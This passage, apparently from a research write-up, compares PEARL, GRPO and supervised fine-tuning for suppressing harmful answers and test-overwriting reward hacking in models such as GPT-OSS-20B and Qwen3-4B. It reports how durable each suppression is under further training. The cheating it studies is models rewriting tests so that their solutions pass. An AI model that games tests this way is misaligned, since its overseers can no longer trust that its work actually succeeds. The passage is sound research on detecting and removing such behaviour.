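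Harmful answers from the broadly misbehaving GPT-OSS-20B fell from 29.5% to 3.2% with GRPO and to 1.0% with PEARL when each method followed a brief round of fine-tuning. Without the fine-tuning, the rates were 0.25% with GRPO and 0.13% with PEARL, or about two responses in 800 and one in 800.

### Whether the behaviour returns after further training

Later fine-tuning can quickly undo a suppression that affects only the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six gradient steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. A loss that mainly restrained changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens kept the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

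He and colleagues retrained their repaired models either on the examples that had taught the behaviour or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples in mathematics and code. These are the exploitation rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
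| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL has the lowest rate in every column, but it also started lowest. The reasoning examples roughly doubled the rate for all three methods. The cheating examples multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 14 after PEARL and by about 8 after GRPO. PEARL's advantage on this behaviour seems to come more from suppressing it further at the start than from slowing its return.

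The broadly misbehaving model gives better evidence of durability. After 18,000 further examples of insecure code, harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 14.8% with supervised fine-tuning, from 3.2% to 6.3% with GRPO, and from 1.0% to 1.7% with PEARL. PEARL's extra samples do not explain its smaller increase. When both methods had 24 samples per prompt and no fine-tuning beforehand, harmful answers rose from 0.50% to 1.50% with GRPO and stayed at about 0.1% with PEARL. Supervised training on recoveries from the same kind of beginnings was much less durable, with harmful answers rising from 1.6% to 12.5%, so training on continuations the model writes itself also contributes to PEARL's durability.

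PEARL does not always win:

- On Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning were level after 500 cheating examples, but fine-tuning was more durable after 2,000. He and colleagues point out that its training data targets the cue directly.
- After the reasoning examples, all the Qwen3-4B models had exploitation rates between 4.0% and 5.2%. Even the failed GRPO model dropped from 74.8% to 5.2%, and the rate after supervised fine-tuning rose less than PEARL's.
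- Reasoning examples did not bring back the broad misbehaviour under any method, so that test could not separate them.
- With four samples per beginning, two forced beginnings per prompt gave a less durable result than one. Eight samples per beginning solved this, at twice the sampling cost.

The experiments did not measure how exploitation varies with $k$, so they do not directly show that PEARL weakened the continuation. A trainer can test both at once by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired coding model on the data planned for its next training stage, then measuring the sampled rate and the forced-beginning curve again.

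### When suppressing the onset is enough

Lowering only the probability of starting the behaviour is enough if the model always writes its responses from the beginning, is used under the conditions in which it was tested, and isn't trained further, and if the developer can accept the remaining rate. At a rate of 0.18%, about 1,800 in a million responses still overwrite the tests.

In ordinary use, a model may have to continue from text in which the penalised behaviour has already begun. Peng and colleagues note that many open models and commercial interfaces let a user supply the beginning of a response. A coding agent may also resume a transcript that another model started, or open a project in which someone has already rewritten half of the tests. The behaviour can also appear after a sound opening, and Lyu and colleagues found that models trained to recover from a harmful beginning recovered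 less well when the harmful text came later in the response.

Repeated sampling makes the behaviour more likely to start at least once. Suppose a system generates 100 solutions to each problem and keeps one that passes the tests. If each solution has a 0.18% chance of overwriting the tests, there is a 16.5% chance that at least one of the 100 does. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, only such a solution passes, so the system keeps it.

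A trainer who expects such uses can add groups that start from saved beginnings, as PEARL does. The trainer can keep the ordinary groups too, since only the ordinary groups directly penalise the start of the behaviour.
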